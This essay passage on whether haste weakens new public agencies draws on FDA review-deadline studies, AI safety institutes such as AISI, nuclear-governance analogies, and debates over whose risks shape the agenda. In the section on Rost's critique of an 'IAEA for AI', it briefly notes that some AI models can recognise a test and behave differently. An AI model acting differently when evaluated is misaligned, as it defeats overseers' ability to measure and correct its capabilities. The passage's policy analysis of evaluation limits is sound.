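The best-known statistical evidence that haste harms official decisions comes from drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on nearly all new drugs by a deadline. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before the deadline were more often withdrawn by regulators later or given a "black box", the most serious warning on an American label.

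FDA staff found errors in the data. The authors published corrected numbers that July, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported:

| Version | Approved near the deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% had severe safety problems | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected gap is still threefold, but the counts behind it are only about 13 drugs against 11. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's own records had also missed many. With counts this small, a few such errors can change the result considerably.

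Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the work with drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They found that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Urgent drugs, which had a six-month limit, were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate then collapsed. There had been no such peak before the law. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They suspected that the deadlines did the most harm to the final stage of review, when reviewers settle the label and the plan for managing risks. They acknowledged that faster access to medicines might outweigh the harm.

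Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed all of this. After correcting what they called clear errors and adding factors that the first team had omitted, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had a reason to defend the agency's record, and Carpenter had a published finding to defend. The evidence on timing is strong, but the evidence on safety is suggestive, and reasonable analysts have reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same drugs.

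The FDA was already an old agency with experienced reviewers when the deadlines arrived, so the dispute is about running an agency and offers little direct evidence about founding one. The nearest parallel in AI is the short test before a model's release. AISI's testers work towards a launch date chosen by a company, much as the FDA's reviewers worked towards a date set by law. But the FDA could refuse a drug, whereas AISI has to stop testing or carry on after the public has the model. The original team, quoted in Psychiatric Times, proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". That would suit AISI too, but AISI would need the laboratories to agree on dates.

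Founders seem to bunch their announcements before deadlines. Sunak announced AISI six days before the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department announced its institute on the summit's first day. There is no dataset of comparable foundings and their later failures that could show whether such timing does harm.

### When politics causes the hurry

Gabriele Gratton, Luigi Guiso, Claudio Michelacci and Massimo Morelli (2021) connect the two explanations in *From Weber to Kafka*. In their model, voters want competent reformers but find it hard to judge whether a law worked, especially if the bureaucracy is slow, so an incompetent politician can pass laws just to look like a reformer. Each additional law gives officials more to interpret and makes them less efficient, which makes the next law even harder to judge. Politicians who expect a short career have more reason to pass such laws, because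 the bad results will probably appear after they leave.

The economists tested the idea on Italy, where corruption scandals destroyed the main governing parties in the early 1990s and politics became much less stable. Poor-quality legislation increased, and bureaucratic efficiency fell. Much else changed in Italy in those years, so instability may not be the only cause. The study also covers a country's laws as a whole and does not follow individual agencies from their founding.

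A short political horizon can cause both a hurried law and a badly designed agency, so haste and politics don't seem to be strict alternatives. A researcher who compared only quick and slow foundings would then blame speed for problems that insecure politicians had caused. The US centre's three names in three years would fit this explanation. Its small budget fits less well, since Congress set it under governments of both parties.

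### Comparisons of the AI bodies

According to Iyer, Araujo, Fort and Guest argued in their 2024 study of the first wave of AI safety institutes that government status gave the institutes authority and some leverage over unwilling companies. That was plausible when the main obstacle was a company's reluctance, but the suspension of AISI's access in September 2026 showed that government status helps little when a more powerful government objects. Araujo, Fort and Guest also responded to the criticism that the institutes duplicate existing bodies. They argued that some overlap can be useful because international organisations are often slow, and the institutes could lend them expertise in return for wider legitimacy.

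Hatz collects the reasons critics think nuclear history is a misleading model for stronger AI bodies, though many proposals borrow from it. AI is a general technology with uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, and experts agree less about the danger than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. AI also changes so quickly and unpredictably that a body modelled on the IAEA could be out of date before it opened.

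Hatz replies that most of the 43 works she reviewed don't need nuclear technology and AI to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others study failures, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, including international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Hatz argues that this history shows a new technology can briefly widen what is politically possible, which is close to Kingdon's policy window. Most of those ideas failed, and she accepts that a single history has no control group.

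The years after 1954 are the part of the nuclear case most relevant to the founding of agencies. Private companies entered the nuclear business then, and the government's safety advisers began to face the kind of commercial pressure that AISI faces now.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for overseeing AI on six qualities, from "strong" to "failing". He included the IAEA as a model that people propose to copy. AISI got "adequate" for accountability because it publishes its methods and some results, but "failing" for the power to correct or stop a system. He noted that if a laboratory refuses access, nothing obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public. The laboratories' voluntary commitments failed on four qualities, but this assessment is somewhat out of date because he wrote before Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside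 their companies.

Rost objects to an "IAEA for AI" because AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges or measure uranium without being cleverer than the people who built the plant. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently. If he is right, AISI would still miss much even with a legal right of entry. Some researchers in Hatz's review think inspectors could avoid part of this problem by checking the chips used to train a model, which are physical objects and easier to count.

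Rost did all the rating himself, and he warned that his sample cannot show whether poor scores for the most capable AI systems come from the difficulty of the technology or from institutions that have had little time to develop, because those systems also have the youngest and weakest oversight.

### Whose risks reach the agenda

Some critics worry more about whose warnings prompted these bodies than about how fast they were built. Experts who sign a statement stress the dangers they study, and a government that responds quickly may adopt their priorities. In March 2023, days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it diverted attention from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that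 the people most affected by AI had hardly any part in the summit. Iyer records the concern that a narrow idea of "safety" at the institutes pushes other harms aside.

Older cases give the charge some weight. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and the first American guidelines dealt with laboratory accidents. British planners prepared for influenza partly because their expert advisers expected it. Nobody needed to act in bad faith in either case, because the experts shaped the work around the danger they knew most about.

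The evidence from AISI is more mixed. Its founding paper covered bias even though it appeared when warnings about extinction were loudest, and ministers later dropped the subject more for political reasons than because of any expert statement. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), of the University of Zurich, also tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from other harms, in a study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

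That answers a claim about public opinion, but it doesn't address staffing inside a small institute, where a scientist testing for biological weapons is not available to test for discrimination. A defender can say that an institute should specialise and leave discrimination to the regulators who already handle it, but this works only if those regulators have the money and technical staff. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found no body coordinating their work.

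### What would prove each side wrong

To test whether haste weakens new agencies, someone would have to take a list like Lewis's and add how long each agency took to create and each later occasion when it could not examine or enforce something it should have. If quick and slow agencies that faced similar opposition failed equally often, speed would not matter much. The dispute over drug deadlines would be easier to settle. If both sides agreed on a single list of warnings and withdrawals and the gap then vanished, the argument that haste does harm would lose its strongest statistical evidence.

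Moe's argument would be weakened if agencies that nobody opposed, and whose founders wanted them to be strong, were still weak whenever the founders were in a rush. A file showing that British ministers drafted legal powers for AISI in 2023 and dropped them to be ready for the Bletchley summit would be a clear example. Zegart's claim that founding defects persist would fail if most of them disappeared in ordinary years. The UK Health Security Agency is evidence against that claim, because it repaired much of its financial control within about two years. The European disease centre supports it, because governments refused to make the centre's recommendations binding even after Covid-19.

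The argument for building first depends on agencies gaining legal powers later. If AISI and the institutes modelled on it still cannot compel developers to cooperate after several more serious incidents, the early start will look like a substitute for a law. Supporters of legislating first have to show that governments that wait do eventually act. Their case would also be weaker if the EU AI Office used its full powers and still learned less about unreleased models than AISI does by asking.

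Rost set out tests for his own theory, saying he would give up his view of secrecy if someone found a very capable system whose overseers could solve the problem just by making the company disclose more. The claims of those who criticize expert statements could be tested against budgets. The critics would be wrong if spending to prevent discrimination and protect privacy and workers' rights held steady or rose in countries that founded AI safety institutes, compared with similar countries that did not.
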